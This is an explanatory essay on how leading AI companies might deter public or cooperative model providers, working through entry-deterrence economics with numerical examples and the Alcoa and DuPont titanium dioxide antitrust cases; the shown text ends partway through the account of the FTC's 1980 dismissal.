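# How Frontier AI Companies Could Deter Public or Cooperative Model Providers

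## How an established firm can keep a public or cooperative rival out

An established firm, or incumbent, deters entry when it profits from making it unprofitable or impractical for another organisation, the entrant, to start supplying the same market. It may do this by setting a low price, building a factory larger than its present customers need, or signing an exclusive contract with the only good distributor. Economists and courts developed much of the theory by studying industries such as aluminium and chemicals, long before companies sold access to AI models.

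In AI, the incumbents are the leading model developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, together with the large chip, cloud and search companies that other developers depend on. Entrants can be ordinary start-ups or organisations with other aims. A public provider is an AI model supplier that a government, a public university or another public body owns or governs. The Swiss federal institutes of technology in Zurich and Lausanne and the Swiss national supercomputing centre together became one when they released the open model Apertus in 2025. A cooperative provider belongs to its members, who are usually also its users. READ-COOP, a European cooperative with archives and universities among its members, supplies models that read historical handwriting.

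None of these organisations comes near the scale of the incumbents, and deterrence is only one possible reason. Training a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability available, is expensive for anyone. Public bodies also buy slowly and pay engineers less. An incumbent that builds data centres to meet demand leaves a newcomer as little room as one that builds to shut it out, so the lack of room doesn't show that the incumbent meant to deter anyone. The same difficulty was central to the dispute over DuPont's titanium dioxide plants in the 1970s.

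### Compute, data and distribution

A model provider has to obtain compute, data and distribution. Compute means the chips, memory, data centres and power used to train a model and run it for users. Data means the text, images and records the model learns from, along with feedback from its users. Distribution means a way to reach those users, such as an app, a search engine, a web browser or a contract with their employer.

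*Old Moats for New Models* (Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, 2024) argues that "complementary assets" protect established AI firms more than secrets do. These assets are whatever else a firm needs to turn know-how into something customers will pay for. The paper builds on David Teece's 1986 argument that an inventor keeps the profits from an invention if it can stop others from copying the knowledge or if it controls these assets. In generative AI, copying is hard to stop. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and engineers take knowledge with them when they change employers. In March 2023, the parameters of Meta's model Llama leaked onto the internet about a week after Meta began taking requests for access. By the end of that year, according to the paper, 30 percent of new language models from start-ups and academic groups drew on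 Llama or its direct descendants. Customers nevertheless went on adopting the proprietary models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in large numbers.

Compute is the most obvious candidate for a barrier to entry. Meta planned to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, which would cost about $10 billion at retail prices. Serving users may cost still more. The paper cites an informal estimate that running ChatGPT for a week cost more than training the model underneath it. According to the paper, if courts require developers to license copyrighted text, only those with deep pockets and good lawyers are likely to assemble a broad enough collection. The paper treats it as too early to tell whether user feedback makes a popular model better and so more popular. The owner of a browser or messaging app has an advantage in distribution because it can put its own model in front of users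 by default. The paper also lists safety procedures and the benchmarks buyers use to compare models as possible barriers. Strict safety rules could widen the incumbents' lead, much as concentration among suppliers of web services rose after Europe adopted its GDPR privacy law.

Universities have kept up where these assets are not scarce. In structural biology, the training data were open, a publicly funded catalogue of protein shapes. The users were specialists who did not need a polished product, and universities could afford the computing. The university-built RoseTTAFold appeared soon after AlphaFold, the protein model from Google's DeepMind. A public provider's chances therefore seem to depend a good deal on which market it picks, and a general-purpose chatbot is about the hardest choice.

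The forecast that a handful of companies would control general-purpose models, while newcomers mostly built applications on top of them, has held up fairly well. Two of the three leading developers of late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, did enter the frontier as start-ups, but both relied on the money and cloud capacity of much larger technology companies. The forecasters' best hope for an open alternative was a "rogue" giant, probably Meta, that gave its models away to weaken its rivals. Instead, the strongest open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, now come from Chinese companies and trail the best closed ones by some months. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) similarly argues that links between chips, cloud platforms, models and products reinforce concentration, while open-weight releases,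 smaller models and rented cloud capacity lower some of the barriers.

These are all advantages that incumbents have. An incumbent deters entry only when it uses an advantage in a way that would be unprofitable if no rival were likely to enter.

### Why a low price is not enough

Limit pricing is the oldest account of how an incumbent might keep a rival out. The incumbent sets its price low enough that entry looks unprofitable, giving up some profit to have the market to itself.

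An entrant cares about the price after it enters, and nothing obliges the incumbent to keep today's price once a rival has arrived. Holt and Scheffman (1988), in *Strategic Business Behavior and Antitrust*, a working paper of the US Federal Trade Commission, illustrate this with an example. Each firm can make a unit for $4, and the entrant can make at most one unit and must pay a fixed cost of $1. At a price of $5 the entrant would only break even, so the incumbent announces that it will charge $5 whatever happens. If the entrant enters anyway, the incumbent can sell one and a half units at $5, for a total margin of $1.50, or one unit at $6, for a margin of $2. It chooses $6, and the entrant makes a profit. An entrant that foresaw this would not believe the announcement. They conclude that price alone does not deter a rival as efficient as the incumbent. The incumbent needs a commitment,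 a step costly enough to reverse that it changes what the incumbent will want to do later.

### Capacity preemption

An established firm can preempt rivals by committing to capacity early, either building or reserving it, so that a later entrant would find too little room in the market. Spence (1977), in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, first formalized this idea. In Spence's model, the incumbent builds enough capacity that an entrant would lose money if the incumbent ran all of it. The incumbent can leave some of it idle as long as nobody enters, and the threat to use it looks credible because the money has already been spent.

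In *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980), Avinash Dixit asked whether the incumbent would carry out its threat. In his model, the incumbent chooses its capacity, the other firm decides whether to enter, and then whoever is in the market chooses how much to sell. Dixit solves the model backwards, starting from what each firm would want to do in the last stage. Up to the capacity it has already built, the incumbent pays only the running cost of an extra unit; beyond that, it must also pay for new capacity. The entrant pays both on every unit. Built capacity therefore makes the incumbent willing to sell more than it otherwise would, but only up to a point, and capacity beyond that point does not add to the deterrent.

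To see the limits, suppose the price is 100 minus the total number of units that all firms sell. Each unit of capacity costs a firm 20 that it can never recover, plus another 20 to run. The entrant must also pay a fixed cost of 200, however much it sells, while the incumbent has already paid any fixed cost it had. For an AI service, the fixed cost roughly corresponds to the training run, capacity to the chips that answer users' requests, and the running cost to power.

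A monopolist that ignored the threat of entry would build capacity for 30 units, charge 70 and earn 30 × (70 − 40) = 900. If the incumbent sells K units, the entrant's best choice is to sell (60 − K)/2, which earns it the square of that number before its fixed cost of 200. When K is 30, the entrant sells 15 units and earns 225, leaving 25 after the fixed cost, so it enters. The price then drops to 55 and the incumbent's profit halves to 450, which is also the most the incumbent can earn if it accepts a rival.

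Two more units of capacity are enough to reverse the entrant's decision.

| Incumbent's capacity | Entrant would sell | Entrant would earn | After fixed cost of 200 | Outcome | Incumbent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 225 | +25 | Enters; price 55 | 450 |
| 32 | 14 | 196 | −4 | Stays out; price 68 | 896 |
| 33.3 | 13.3 | 178 | −22 | Stays out; price 66.7 | 889 |

With a capacity of 32, just above the 31.7 at which the entrant breaks even, the incumbent gives up only 4 of its 900 profit and avoids losing 450. The entrant has good reason to believe that the incumbent would run all 32 units after entry. The price would then be 54, and selling the last unit would bring in 22, which is the price minus the 32 the incumbent loses by lowering the price on everything else it sells. That is more than the running cost of 20. At a capacity of 35, the last unit would bring in only 17.5,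 so the incumbent would leave some capacity idle and the entrant would know it. The largest capacity the incumbent would fully use is 33.3, and an entrant facing it would still earn 178 before its fixed cost.

Spence's and Dixit's accounts lead to different results when the fixed cost is low, say 50 instead of 200. On Spence's assumption, the incumbent could build 46 units of capacity. An entrant who believed that all 46 would run would expect to sell 7 and earn 49, so it would stay out. The incumbent would then run 40 of its 46 units and earn 680, well above 450. On Dixit's assumption, the incumbent would cut back to 33.3 once the rival entered. The entrant would earn 178 against a fixed cost of 50, so the extra capacity would not keep it out and would be wasted.

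In the version with a fixed cost of 200, the incumbent uses all its capacity. An investigator looking for idle capacity as evidence of deterrence would find only a firm slightly larger than a textbook monopolist. Deterrence can involve idle capacity under other assumptions. The course notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation* record an exception that Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer found in 1985, in markets where a firm's best response to more output from its rival is to produce more itself. In *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* (2000), by Allen, Deneckere and colleagues, the firms fix their capacity in turn and then compete on price, and a successful incumbent may again hold capacity it does not use. Idle capacity therefore suggests deterrence, but its absence does not rule deterrence out.

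Deterrence also fails if the entrant's fixed cost falls below 178, because no credible capacity then keeps it out. A government grant of more than 22 towards a fixed cost of 200 has the same effect. Smaller grants achieve almost nothing. With a grant of 10, the incumbent raises its capacity from 31.7 to 32.4 and loses about 3 in profit, and the entrant still stays out. With a grant of 23, the incumbent's profit drops from 889 to 450. An incumbent near the threshold would therefore gain by spending up to about 440 to stop the grant by other means, including lobbying, so even a modest subsidy could meet disproportionate resistance.

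Deterring entry can lower or raise total welfare. In this example, buyers gain about 500 from entry, while the two sellers together earn about 420 less than the incumbent would alone, so entry raises total welfare by about 80. In Holt and Scheffman's example, the deterring investment also lowers the incumbent's running cost, and total welfare rises from 5.5 to 6.5 even though buyers pay the same price.

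### How much a capacity threat can protect

*Economies of Scale and Barriers to Entry* (Schmalensee, 1981) derives an upper limit on the profit that scale economies can protect. It assumes that unit costs fall until a plant reaches some minimum efficient size and then stay level, and that an entrant has to build at least that size. To keep the entrant out, the incumbent must sell so much that the entrant's output would push the price down to cost. This threat is credible only if the incumbent's last units would still cover their running cost after entry. Under these conditions, the present value of the excess profit that the incumbent can protect is at most the capital cost of one plant of minimum efficient size. In the example above, unit costs keep falling as output grows because the fixed cost is spread over more units, and the limit is looser, at twice the entrant's whole outlay. That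 outlay is 480 (the fixed cost plus capacity for 14 units), so the limit is 960, and the incumbent's actual profit is 896.

The bound can be used to check claims about AI. If a competitive model and the chips to serve it cost a billion dollars, economies of scale could not by themselves protect an incumbent's excess profits of fifty billion. Most of the protection would have to come from something else, such as distribution, exclusive data or a better product.

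The bound also assumes that the incumbent's capacity is sunk. Chips are less sunk than aluminium smelters because their owner can rent them out or put them to another use. If the incumbent could recover half the cost of its capacity this way, its real cost of running a unit would be 30, because it would give up 10 in rent, and its largest credible output would drop from 33.3 to 26.7. The entrant would then earn 278 and enter. A chip hoard therefore deters entry best when the chips have few other uses, or when the incumbent has committed by contract to running them for its own service. Holt and Scheffman add that the entrant can choose its equipment later, which makes early investment risky for the incumbent when technology is changing fast.

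*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis, points in the opposite direction for AI. It compares the full cost of a newly built data centre with the running cost of chips that incumbents have already paid for. Even in 2027, when Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive and newcomers have their best year of the period, the new build costs 1.9 to 2.0 times as much per unit of memory traffic. The advantage renews itself, since whoever bought the previous generation always holds the cheap old chips. A memory shortage makes entry harder still, because newcomers pay more and incumbents keep their old machines in service for longer, which holds prices down. All this could happen without any intent to deter rivals, as the incumbents may simply be buying what they need each year.

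Unlike an aluminium producer, an AI developer can deter entry by choosing how much of its product to give away. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models a developer that can deter a possible second entrant through openness or price. If the developer keeps its model closed enough, the entrant cannot make money and stays out, even when the developer charges the full monopoly price. If it relies on price, it must commit to a low fee, and it earns less. Closing the model is therefore more attractive wherever it works, but, like capacity, it fails to deter entry when the cost of entry is low enough. The paper's thresholds are theoretical, and it does not estimate where real companies stand.

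### Contracts, refusals and prices below cost

Incumbents can also deter rivals by means other than capacity. An exclusive contract bars a supplier, distributor or customer from dealing with the incumbent's rivals. Foreclosure denies rivals an input or customers they need to compete. Predatory pricing is selling below cost to drive rivals out or keep them out. The incumbent expects to earn the losses back later through high prices, which is called recoupment.

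An established firm can shut out rivals without refusing to deal with them. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) presents a formal model of companies that run large models and also sell applications built on them. In it, such a company can profit by giving rival applications worse terms of access, without pricing anything below cost. The paper's numbers are illustrative, so it shows that the strategy could be profitable but not how often companies use it. An incumbent could likewise give worse terms to a public provider that rents compute from its cloud. Holt and Scheffman mention another tactic, in which a dominant firm "overbuys" a critical input to raise its price for smaller competitors.

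Economists of the 1970s doubted that predatory pricing was rational. Salop (1981), in *Strategy, Predation, and Antitrust Analysis*, sets out their reasoning. The predator sells more than its victim, so it loses more by pricing below cost. An equally efficient entrant can borrow to cover its smaller losses until the predator gives up, and a predator that foresees this never starts. Salop objects that this argument assumes everyone knows everyone else's costs and prospects. If an entrant or its lender can't tell whether the incumbent has low costs or is bluffing, a price war can be rational even for an incumbent with no real advantage. The argument also requires what Salop calls a "strong-willed and sophisticated banker", and a public or cooperative provider depends on a parliament or its members for its funding.

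### What changes when the entrant is public or cooperative

In the worked example, a profit-seeking entrant stays out when the incumbent's capacity is 32, because it would lose 4 and its owners consider only their own profit. Yet entry would cut the price from 68 to 54, and buyers would together gain 546. A government that counted its citizens' gains would accept a loss of 4. So would a cooperative whose members made up as little as one percent of the market, since their share of the gain would be about 5.5. The incumbent would need much more capacity to deter an entrant that counted the gains of all its customers.

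Sexton and Sexton (1987), in *Cooperatives as Entrants*, modelled a coalition of customers as a possible entrant and found that its contest with the incumbent can differ considerably from the usual one. They concluded that potential cooperatives may play a powerful part in keeping prices down. *Endogenous Market Structure and the Cooperative Firm* reaches the related result that when possible entrants include cooperatives, an incumbent must act so aggressively to keep them out that its expected profit falls, sometimes so far that it would not have entered the market itself.

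An incumbent can deter a cooperative by offering its potential members better terms. Sexton's *The Role of Cooperatives in Increasingly Concentrated Agricultural Markets* describes this for farmers who sell to a processor. If the farmers could gain a surplus by running their own plant, the processor has to leave them only that surplus minus the cost of starting the plant. For example, if the farmers would gain 300 before a start-up cost of 200, terms worth slightly more than 100 are enough to keep them, and the processor keeps just under 200. The cooperative never opens, but the farmers are still better off than if they had been unable to threaten to start one, though probably only for as long as the threat remains credible.

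A cooperative rival remains a threat only if its members are organised, and organising takes money and patience. Sexton summarises later work with Robert Innes in which forming the coalition is expensive, though the cost per member falls as the group grows. The farmers' power to resist then shrinks sharply, because the incumbent can turn the cost of organising into profit. The users of a general-purpose AI service are far more scattered than the lettuce growers of one valley. A lower price after entry would also benefit non-members, so each user has some reason to leave the organising to others.

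A public provider does not have to recruit members, and the state can pay its losses for years. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* predicts that state-owned chip fleets will serve open-weight models at prices set without regard to recovering costs. A state can also commit in advance, as an incumbent does. Once it has built a national supercomputer and trained a model, it has already spent the 200 in the worked example. The provider can then cover its remaining costs as long as the incumbent's capacity is below 60, and 60 is far more than an incumbent would find worth running.

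A public provider does not control its own budget. Ministers and legislators decide whether to renew it, and they look at what the incumbents are offering that year. Suppose an incumbent facing a possible public rival charges government agencies 54 rather than 68. The sponsor compares the public model with a service that is already cheap and probably better, and sees no reason to fund the public model. This seems reasonable, but the incumbent may be charging the lower price only because a public rival is possible. The sponsor has no assurance that the price will stay low if it cancels the project.

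## Alcoa: capacity built ahead of demand, and the public plants that ended its monopoly

From 1909 to 1940 the Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa) was the only company that smelted aluminium in the United States. Its main patents had expired by 1909, but it kept expanding before anyone else could enter. In 1945 a federal appeals court held that this expansion was a way of excluding rivals. The government then set up two competitors by selling them plants it had built for the Second World War.

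### How Alcoa kept the market after its patents expired

Smelters make primary aluminium by passing a strong electric current through alumina, a powder refined from the ore bauxite. Alcoa controlled the patent on this process until 1906 and held an exclusive licence to a much cheaper version until 1909. It also kept rivals out through at least three contracts that barred power companies from supplying any other aluminium maker, and through four successive cartels with foreign producers that restricted imports. In 1912 the government sued and obtained a decree against these restrictions. Alcoa failed to disclose several of the power contracts at the time and later said it had forgotten them.

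Alcoa had two plants in 1912 and made less than 42 million pounds of metal a year. By the 1930s it had five plants and made up to 327 million pounds a year. Judge Learned Hand (1945), in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America*, counted "at least one or two abortive attempts" by others to enter the industry, but nobody else in the country produced any of the metal.

Alcoa's market share depends on which metal is counted. Counting only primary metal, including imports, its share averaged just over 90 percent in the last five years before the trial. Adding metal recovered from scrap gives about 64 percent. The trial judge counted scrap but left out the metal that Alcoa made into its own products, and arrived at 33 percent. Hand thought that 90 percent was enough for a monopoly, that 64 was doubtful and that 33 was certainly too little. He excluded scrap because Alcoa had originally made the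 metal and could allow for its return when deciding how much to produce.

Alcoa's prices were not obviously high. Its profits over half a century were about 10 percent a year on invested capital, and Hand found it hard to avoid concluding that potential imports had held prices down. He did not consider this a defence, because the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American law against monopolies, forbids a company to monopolize a market even if it charges a fair price.

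### Expansion as exclusion

A company does not break the Sherman Act if its monopoly comes about by accident. Hand's examples were a market with room for only one efficient plant and a company that outlasts its competitors through "superior skill, foresight and industry". Alcoa claimed that its monopoly had arisen in this way. Hand answered that nothing had compelled it to keep "doubling and redoubling its capacity before others entered the field". He could think of no more effective way to exclude competitors than to take each opportunity as it opened and meet every newcomer with new capacity, backed by an experienced organisation with established customers.

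Hand was willing to assume that Alcoa had behaved honestly since 1912, and he did not ask whether it had built its plants to deter rivals. In economics, entry deterrence covers only conduct that is profitable because it keeps rivals out, and the case did not settle whether Alcoa's plants fit that definition. Hand's account of imports suggests an ordinary explanation for the plants. If foreign producers stood ready to sell more as soon as the American price rose, holding back output would only have lost Alcoa sales. Building enough to meet demand at the existing price would then have been the most profitable course even if no American company had considered entering. But the tariff and shipping costs gave Alcoa some freedom to raise its price, and a monopolist that used this freedom without fear of entry would have built less.

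Critics object that the opinion penalizes companies for forecasting demand well. They can cite Hand, who wrote that the law should not punish a company for winning after urging it to compete. A company that took the ruling literally would have to leave some demand unmet for a rival to supply, and its customers would pay more until one arrived. Hand also gave no measure of how much capacity is too much. This criticism of his test seems right to me, though building capacity ahead of demand can deter rivals, as he described.

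Hand relied on what Alcoa had done to keep its market share. EBSCO's *Alcoa Is Convicted of Violating the Sherman Antitrust Act* therefore overstates the ruling when it reports that the court convicted Alcoa on its large share alone, although the company had committed no predatory acts. Hand also held that from 1925 to 1932 Alcoa had unlawfully squeezed rival makers of aluminium sheet, who had to buy their metal from Alcoa while competing with its sheet. His finding on primary aluminium did not depend on the squeeze, however, so the objection about forecasting still stands. The Supreme Court quoted his passage on capacity with approval in 1946, and the Federal Trade Commission later had to decide how far it applied to DuPont's titanium dioxide plants.

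### Ore and water power

The government also accused Alcoa of buying up bauxite and water-power sites it did not need, so that nobody else could have them. Hand treated this charge differently from the one about plants, holding that it depended on intent. If Alcoa had bought the bauxite for what it honestly believed to be its future needs, the purchases were innocent. The trial judge had heard Alcoa's chairman, Arthur V. Davis, testify for seven weeks and believed him, and the appeals court found no reason to overrule that judgment.

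Some of the evidence favoured Alcoa. It owned about 48 percent of the known high-grade bauxite in the United States in 1940, but at its rate of use this would have lasted less than eight years, according to Judge Knox, who later decided the remedy (*United States v. Aluminum Co. of America*, 1950). Alcoa also sold ore to anyone who wanted to buy it.

Alcoa had not fully used some of its water-power sites, but Hand thought this was weak evidence of a plan to exclude competitors, because the company's output had grown so fast. The most suspicious purchase was on the Saguenay River in Canada. In 1924 the Uihlein brothers, who owned a bauxite deposit, talked to the financier James B. Duke about buying power there for their own smelter. The next year Alcoa bought a neighbouring site from Duke, but never used its power to make aluminium. The courts accepted Alcoa's explanation that it had planned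 to use the site later and that the Uihleins had already given up.

A fast-growing company can nearly always say that it will need the inputs one day, and this will often be true. AI companies that reserve chips, memory or power years ahead could say the same.

### The wartime plants

In May 1941 the government asked Alcoa how to increase the supply of aluminium. Alcoa proposed, among other things, that the government build a large smelter and let Alcoa manage it for twenty years, and that after the emergency the smelter's output not be "prejudicial to the privately owned plants". Under the contract they signed that August, the government paid for and owned the new plants, while Alcoa chose the sites, built the plants and then leased them from the government. A Senate committee under Harry Truman complained that the terms were too favourable to Alcoa, and the government tightened them in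 December.

Reynolds Metals, until then a maker of aluminium foil, also began smelting in 1941, with a government loan. By March 1944 the government's plants accounted for more than half of American output, and Alcoa was running them.

| Million pounds a year | Capacity, end of 1940 | Output, March 1944 | Capacity, 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcoa's own plants | 490 (100%) | 828 (36%) | 740 (51%) |
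| Government plants leased to Alcoa | none | 1,293 (56%) | none |
| Reynolds | none | 202 (9%), including Olin | 450 (31%) |
| Kaiser | none | none | 265 (18%) |

The figures for 1940 and 1950 come from Knox and those for 1944 from Hand. The total fell after the war because several of the government's smelters closed.

Hand declined to break Alcoa up in 1945 because nobody could yet tell who would end up with the government's plants. Under the Surplus Property Act of 1944, the agencies selling the plants and other surplus property were to discourage monopoly and foster new independent companies. Before negotiating the sale of any plant that had cost more than a million dollars, they had to notify the Attorney General, who would advise whether the sale would violate antitrust law.

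### Selling to the weaker bidder

Alcoa's leases ran until 1947 and 1948, but the government could cancel them if the plants ran at less than 40 percent of capacity for six months. Output had dropped just below that level by July 1945. The government gave notice and offered temporary one-year leases instead, which Alcoa rejected as impracticable. Alcoa preferred a plan under which it could buy or lease several of the best plants and the court would be asked to tolerate a market share of up to 75 percent. The Surplus Property Board rejected this plan in September.

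In October Alcoa offered to lease the large alumina plant at Hurricane Creek, Arkansas, on better financial terms than the government later got from Reynolds. An incumbent can often afford to offer more than an entrant. In the previous section's worked example, the entrant stood to gain 25 from entering and the incumbent stood to lose 450, so the incumbent would outbid the entrant for any plant that made entry possible. If the government had wanted only the most money, it would have leased the plant to Alcoa and strengthened the monopoly. The Justice Department objected to Alcoa's offer, and Reynolds got the lease in April 1946.

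Kaiser, a newcomer to aluminium, took over other plants that year. Both companies bought most of their plants in 1949, paying 5 percent down and the rest over twenty-five years at 4 percent interest. They could also pay in aluminium for the government's stockpile. Knox estimated that, for the plants sold in 1949, Reynolds paid about $45 million less than its plants were worth and Kaiser about $27 million less.

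### Patents and electricity

Even once built, the Hurricane Creek plant could use cheap local ore only with a process that Alcoa had patented. In January 1946 the head of the disposal programme, Stuart Symington, publicly accused Alcoa of using its patents to obstruct the lease to Reynolds. Within days Alcoa offered a free licence, on condition that it could freely use any improvements the licensees patented. A wider agreement in 1948 gave the two newcomers access to the other patents they needed, some free and the rest at modest royalties. Knox later cancelled the condition about improvements, reasoning that Reynolds and Kaiser would have little incentive to do research if their largest competitor could use the results. He noted that Alcoa had 762 research staff, while the two companies together had about 88.

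Which smelters survived depended on the price and supply of electricity. Knox estimated that a smelter's owner could pay at most about 4 mills (0.4 cents) per kilowatt hour and still compete. Both of Kaiser's smelters and two of Reynolds's four used power from the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sold electricity from dams on the Columbia River. Kaiser paid about 2 mills. The government found no buyer in the industry for four other smelters it owned. Power for two of them had cost about 6.5 mills during the war, and nobody could be sure of getting it at any price.

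### Why the new companies survived

Reynolds and Kaiser had cheap plants, long-term public power and a growing market. In the terms of the worked example, the government had paid enough of their fixed cost to take them well past the threshold for profitable entry. Even so, private investors mostly stayed away. The industry's only postwar share issue raised about $8 million for Kaiser.

Reynolds and Kaiser remained vulnerable. When orders fell in 1947, Reynolds ran so short of cash that it shut a smelter and sold about half its stake in a subsidiary. Kaiser bought 92 percent of its bauxite from Alcoa over three years, and its smelting costs were about 10 percent higher than Alcoa's.

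Alcoa could have made things harder for Reynolds and Kaiser, but it lent or sold them alumina when they ran short, and a Kaiser executive testified that Alcoa had never used unfair methods. Alcoa also had a strong reason to behave well because a court was still deciding whether to break it up. In 1947 it refused to buy surplus metal from Reynolds because its lawyers thought the purchase might look bad in the case.

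The government paid for the aluminium plants and sold them cheaply to private companies, so it never became a lasting supplier itself. A single transfer of smelters helps a new competitor for longer than a single transfer of AI chips would. In 1949 Alcoa was still running a smelter it had built between 1900 and 1903, whereas a government that gave a newcomer chips would have to replace them within a few years.

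### The judgments of 1950 and 1957

In 1948 the government asked the court to split Alcoa up. Knox refused in 1950, partly because he did not want to damage an efficient producer of a metal the military needed. He also doubted that a company carved out of Alcoa could compete with two rivals that had bought their plants at subsidized prices.

Knox was more worried about Aluminium Limited, the Canadian company Alcoa had formed in 1928 to hold its foreign properties. Nine people, most of them from the Mellon and Davis families, owned about 46 percent of Alcoa and 45 percent of Limited. Limited could make aluminium, pay the tariff and still have lower costs than every American producer. Between 1946 and September 1949, Alcoa bought 61 percent of the primary aluminium that Limited sold in the United States. Knox found no favouritism in this, but he thought people who owned both companies had little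 reason to want them to compete. He ordered the main shareholders to give up their stock in one or the other, and he gave the government five years to ask for further remedies.

Knox had also predicted that no new American producer was likely to appear, but the Korean War soon changed the outlook. According to Cashin's *United States v. Aluminum Company of America* (1957), the government encouraged companies to build smelters by letting them write off most of the cost against tax in five years and by promising to buy metal they could not sell. With this help, Alcoa added about 410 million pounds of annual capacity, Kaiser about 456 million and Reynolds about 360 million. In 1955 the copper company Anaconda opened a smelter in Montana that could make 120 million pounds a year, using Bonneville power and alumina bought from Reynolds. It accepted the tax relief but declined the purchase guarantee,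 which would have obliged it to sell metal to independent manufacturers.

Adding these plants to the 1950 figures gives Alcoa roughly 41 percent of national capacity, Reynolds 29, Kaiser 26 and Anaconda 4. This time the government asked only for another five years in which it could seek a break-up. The court refused, and the case ended twenty years after it had begun.

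## DuPont's titanium dioxide plants: telling deterrence from ordinary growth

Judge Hand did not have to decide whether Alcoa would have built the same plants if nobody else had wanted to make aluminium. Thirty years later, planners at the chemical company DuPont came close to answering that question for their own business in titanium dioxide, the white pigment in paint, paper and plastics. They compared a plan to grow with the market against a plan to take nearly all of its growth, and estimated what rivals would do in each case. The Federal Trade Commission charged DuPont in 1978 with trying to monopolize the market, and its commissioners dismissed the case in October 1980. *In the Matter of E. I. DuPont de Nemours & Company* (1980) quotes many of the planners' papers.

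### A cheaper way to make the pigment

For decades, manufacturers made titanium dioxide pigment by dissolving ilmenite, a common low-grade ore, in sulphuric acid. This sulfate process leaves about three and a half tons of waste for every ton of pigment. The newer chloride process runs continuously, so it benefits more from large plants. Other companies could run it only on rutile, a scarcer high-grade ore, but DuPont learned to run it on ilmenite. DuPont finished its first commercial unit in 1948 at Edge Moor, Delaware, but needed about three years to get it working properly.

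Australian rutile was cheap in the 1960s, so this skill brought little advantage at first, and DuPont even built a rutile plant in California. Around 1970 rutile ran short and its price rose sharply, while new pollution rules raised the cost of sulfate plants. A pound of pigment then cost DuPont about 16 cents to make and its competitors about 21.

DuPont's lead over other chloride producers seems to have come mostly from the size of its plants. According to the lecture slides *Preemptive Capacity Expansion in the Titanium Dioxide Industry*, the rutile chloride process cost only about 2 percent more than DuPont's process in 1972, while the sulfate process cost about 20 percent more. Doubling the size of a chloride plant cut its unit cost by about 14 percent, and only DuPont had large ones. To catch up, a rival would have had to find enough new customers for a large plant's output. It would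 also have had to learn to run that plant on ilmenite, which DuPont thought would take five to ten years.

### Growing with the market, or taking its growth

Early in 1972 DuPont planned to raise its sales from 218,000 tons in 1971 to 301,000 tons in 1976, mainly by enlarging its plant at New Johnsonville, Tennessee. It did not expect to need another site until about 1980. On 25 May A. H. Geil, the head of the pigments department, proposed a much larger expansion to the executive committee. He expected American demand to rise from 713,000 tons in 1971 to between 1 and 1.1 million in 1980, and most of the sulfate plants to close. With enough new capacity, DuPont could raise its market share from about 31 percent to 56 percent by 1980 and perhaps 65 percent by 1985. The committee agreed in principle the same month.

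DuPont later attributed its change of plan to the economic recovery, a surcharge on imports and the closure of rivals' plants. The Commission's lawyers responded that most of these events had happened before DuPont adopted the smaller plan, and the commissioners agreed. That weakens DuPont's explanation, though a company may take a few months to see an opportunity.

The larger plan did match the demand DuPont expected, but it left hardly any room for other companies to expand. DuPont forecast that annual demand would grow by 330,000 tons between 1972 and 1980 and that its competitors would lose a net 60,000 tons of capacity, leaving a gap of 390,000 tons. By the commissioners' figures, enlarging DuPont's three existing plants as far as practical would fill about 245,000 tons of this. The remaining 145,000 tons was roughly the output of one efficient production line, which DuPont eventually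 decided to build at De Lisle, Mississippi.

DuPont wanted prices high enough to pay for its new plants, but it also had reasons to limit them. In June 1972 a smaller producer, Kerr-McGee, announced an increase of 2 cents a pound. J. E. Kramer, DuPont's sales director for pigments, advised against matching it because a higher price would "permit them to expand production facilities". DuPont held its price, and Kerr-McGee had to settle for a smaller increase. In 1975, 1976 and 1977 competitors again announced increases, then withdrew or reduced them when DuPont would not go as far. Each time, DuPont had ordinary reasons for not going further, such as weak demand, competition from imports or promises to large customers.

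DuPont also refused to license its process. When the second-largest producer, NL Industries, asked for a licence in 1974, DuPont's research manager, Harold Clark, advised against it. He thought NL had enough customers to take the sales DuPont needed to make its new plants profitable, and that DuPont would earn more by raising its market share than by collecting royalties.

### The decision to go ahead with De Lisle

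The forecasts were badly wrong. Demand in 1977 was about the same as in 1972. According to a 1979 Washington Monthly article, DuPont had predicted that every sulfate plant except NL's in St Louis would close by the end of the decade. When the article appeared, only the St Louis plant had closed.

During the 1975 recession, the De Lisle plant had to compete with other DuPont projects for money, and planners compared it with a plan to hold DuPont's market share at 43 percent. Under that plan, they expected competitors to add 160,000 tons of capacity by 1981 and DuPont's discounted cash flow over ten years to be $14 million. If De Lisle opened at the end of 1979, they expected competitors to add only 50,000 tons, DuPont's share to reach 55 percent, and its discounted cash flow to be $73 million.

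The planners also projected that, with De Lisle, the price of pigment would be lower in 1980 but 2 cents a pound higher by 1985, a long-run difference of about 3 percent. From the same printout, the Commission's lawyers calculated that customers would first save $186 million and then lose $573 million. They said DuPont stood to gain the difference, $387 million, between 1975 and 1992.

Clark testified that the 2-cent gap came from a forecast that competitors would build too much at once if DuPont held back. A computer then extended the gap mechanically from 1985 to 1992, so the long-run total deserves little weight. But Clark's account doesn't rule out deterrence, because it attributes the higher prices with De Lisle entirely to competitors not building.

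### Why the Commission dismissed the case

The complaint accused DuPont of expanding enough to take substantially all the growth in American demand, and of setting prices to hold back smaller producers and keep foreign ones out. The Commission considered making DuPont sell De Lisle and one of its two large older plants, and license its technology without royalties. The government already owned the plants it sold to Reynolds and Kaiser after the war, but it would have had to take the titanium dioxide plants from DuPont, which had built them.

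An illegal attempt to monopolize has three elements: a specific intent to control prices or destroy competition, conduct that excludes rivals, and a dangerous probability of success. The commissioners thought DuPont was on the verge of monopoly power. They also found that its planners had meant to keep prices below the level at which competitors would expand, but the commissioners could not tell how much this had affected any particular price.

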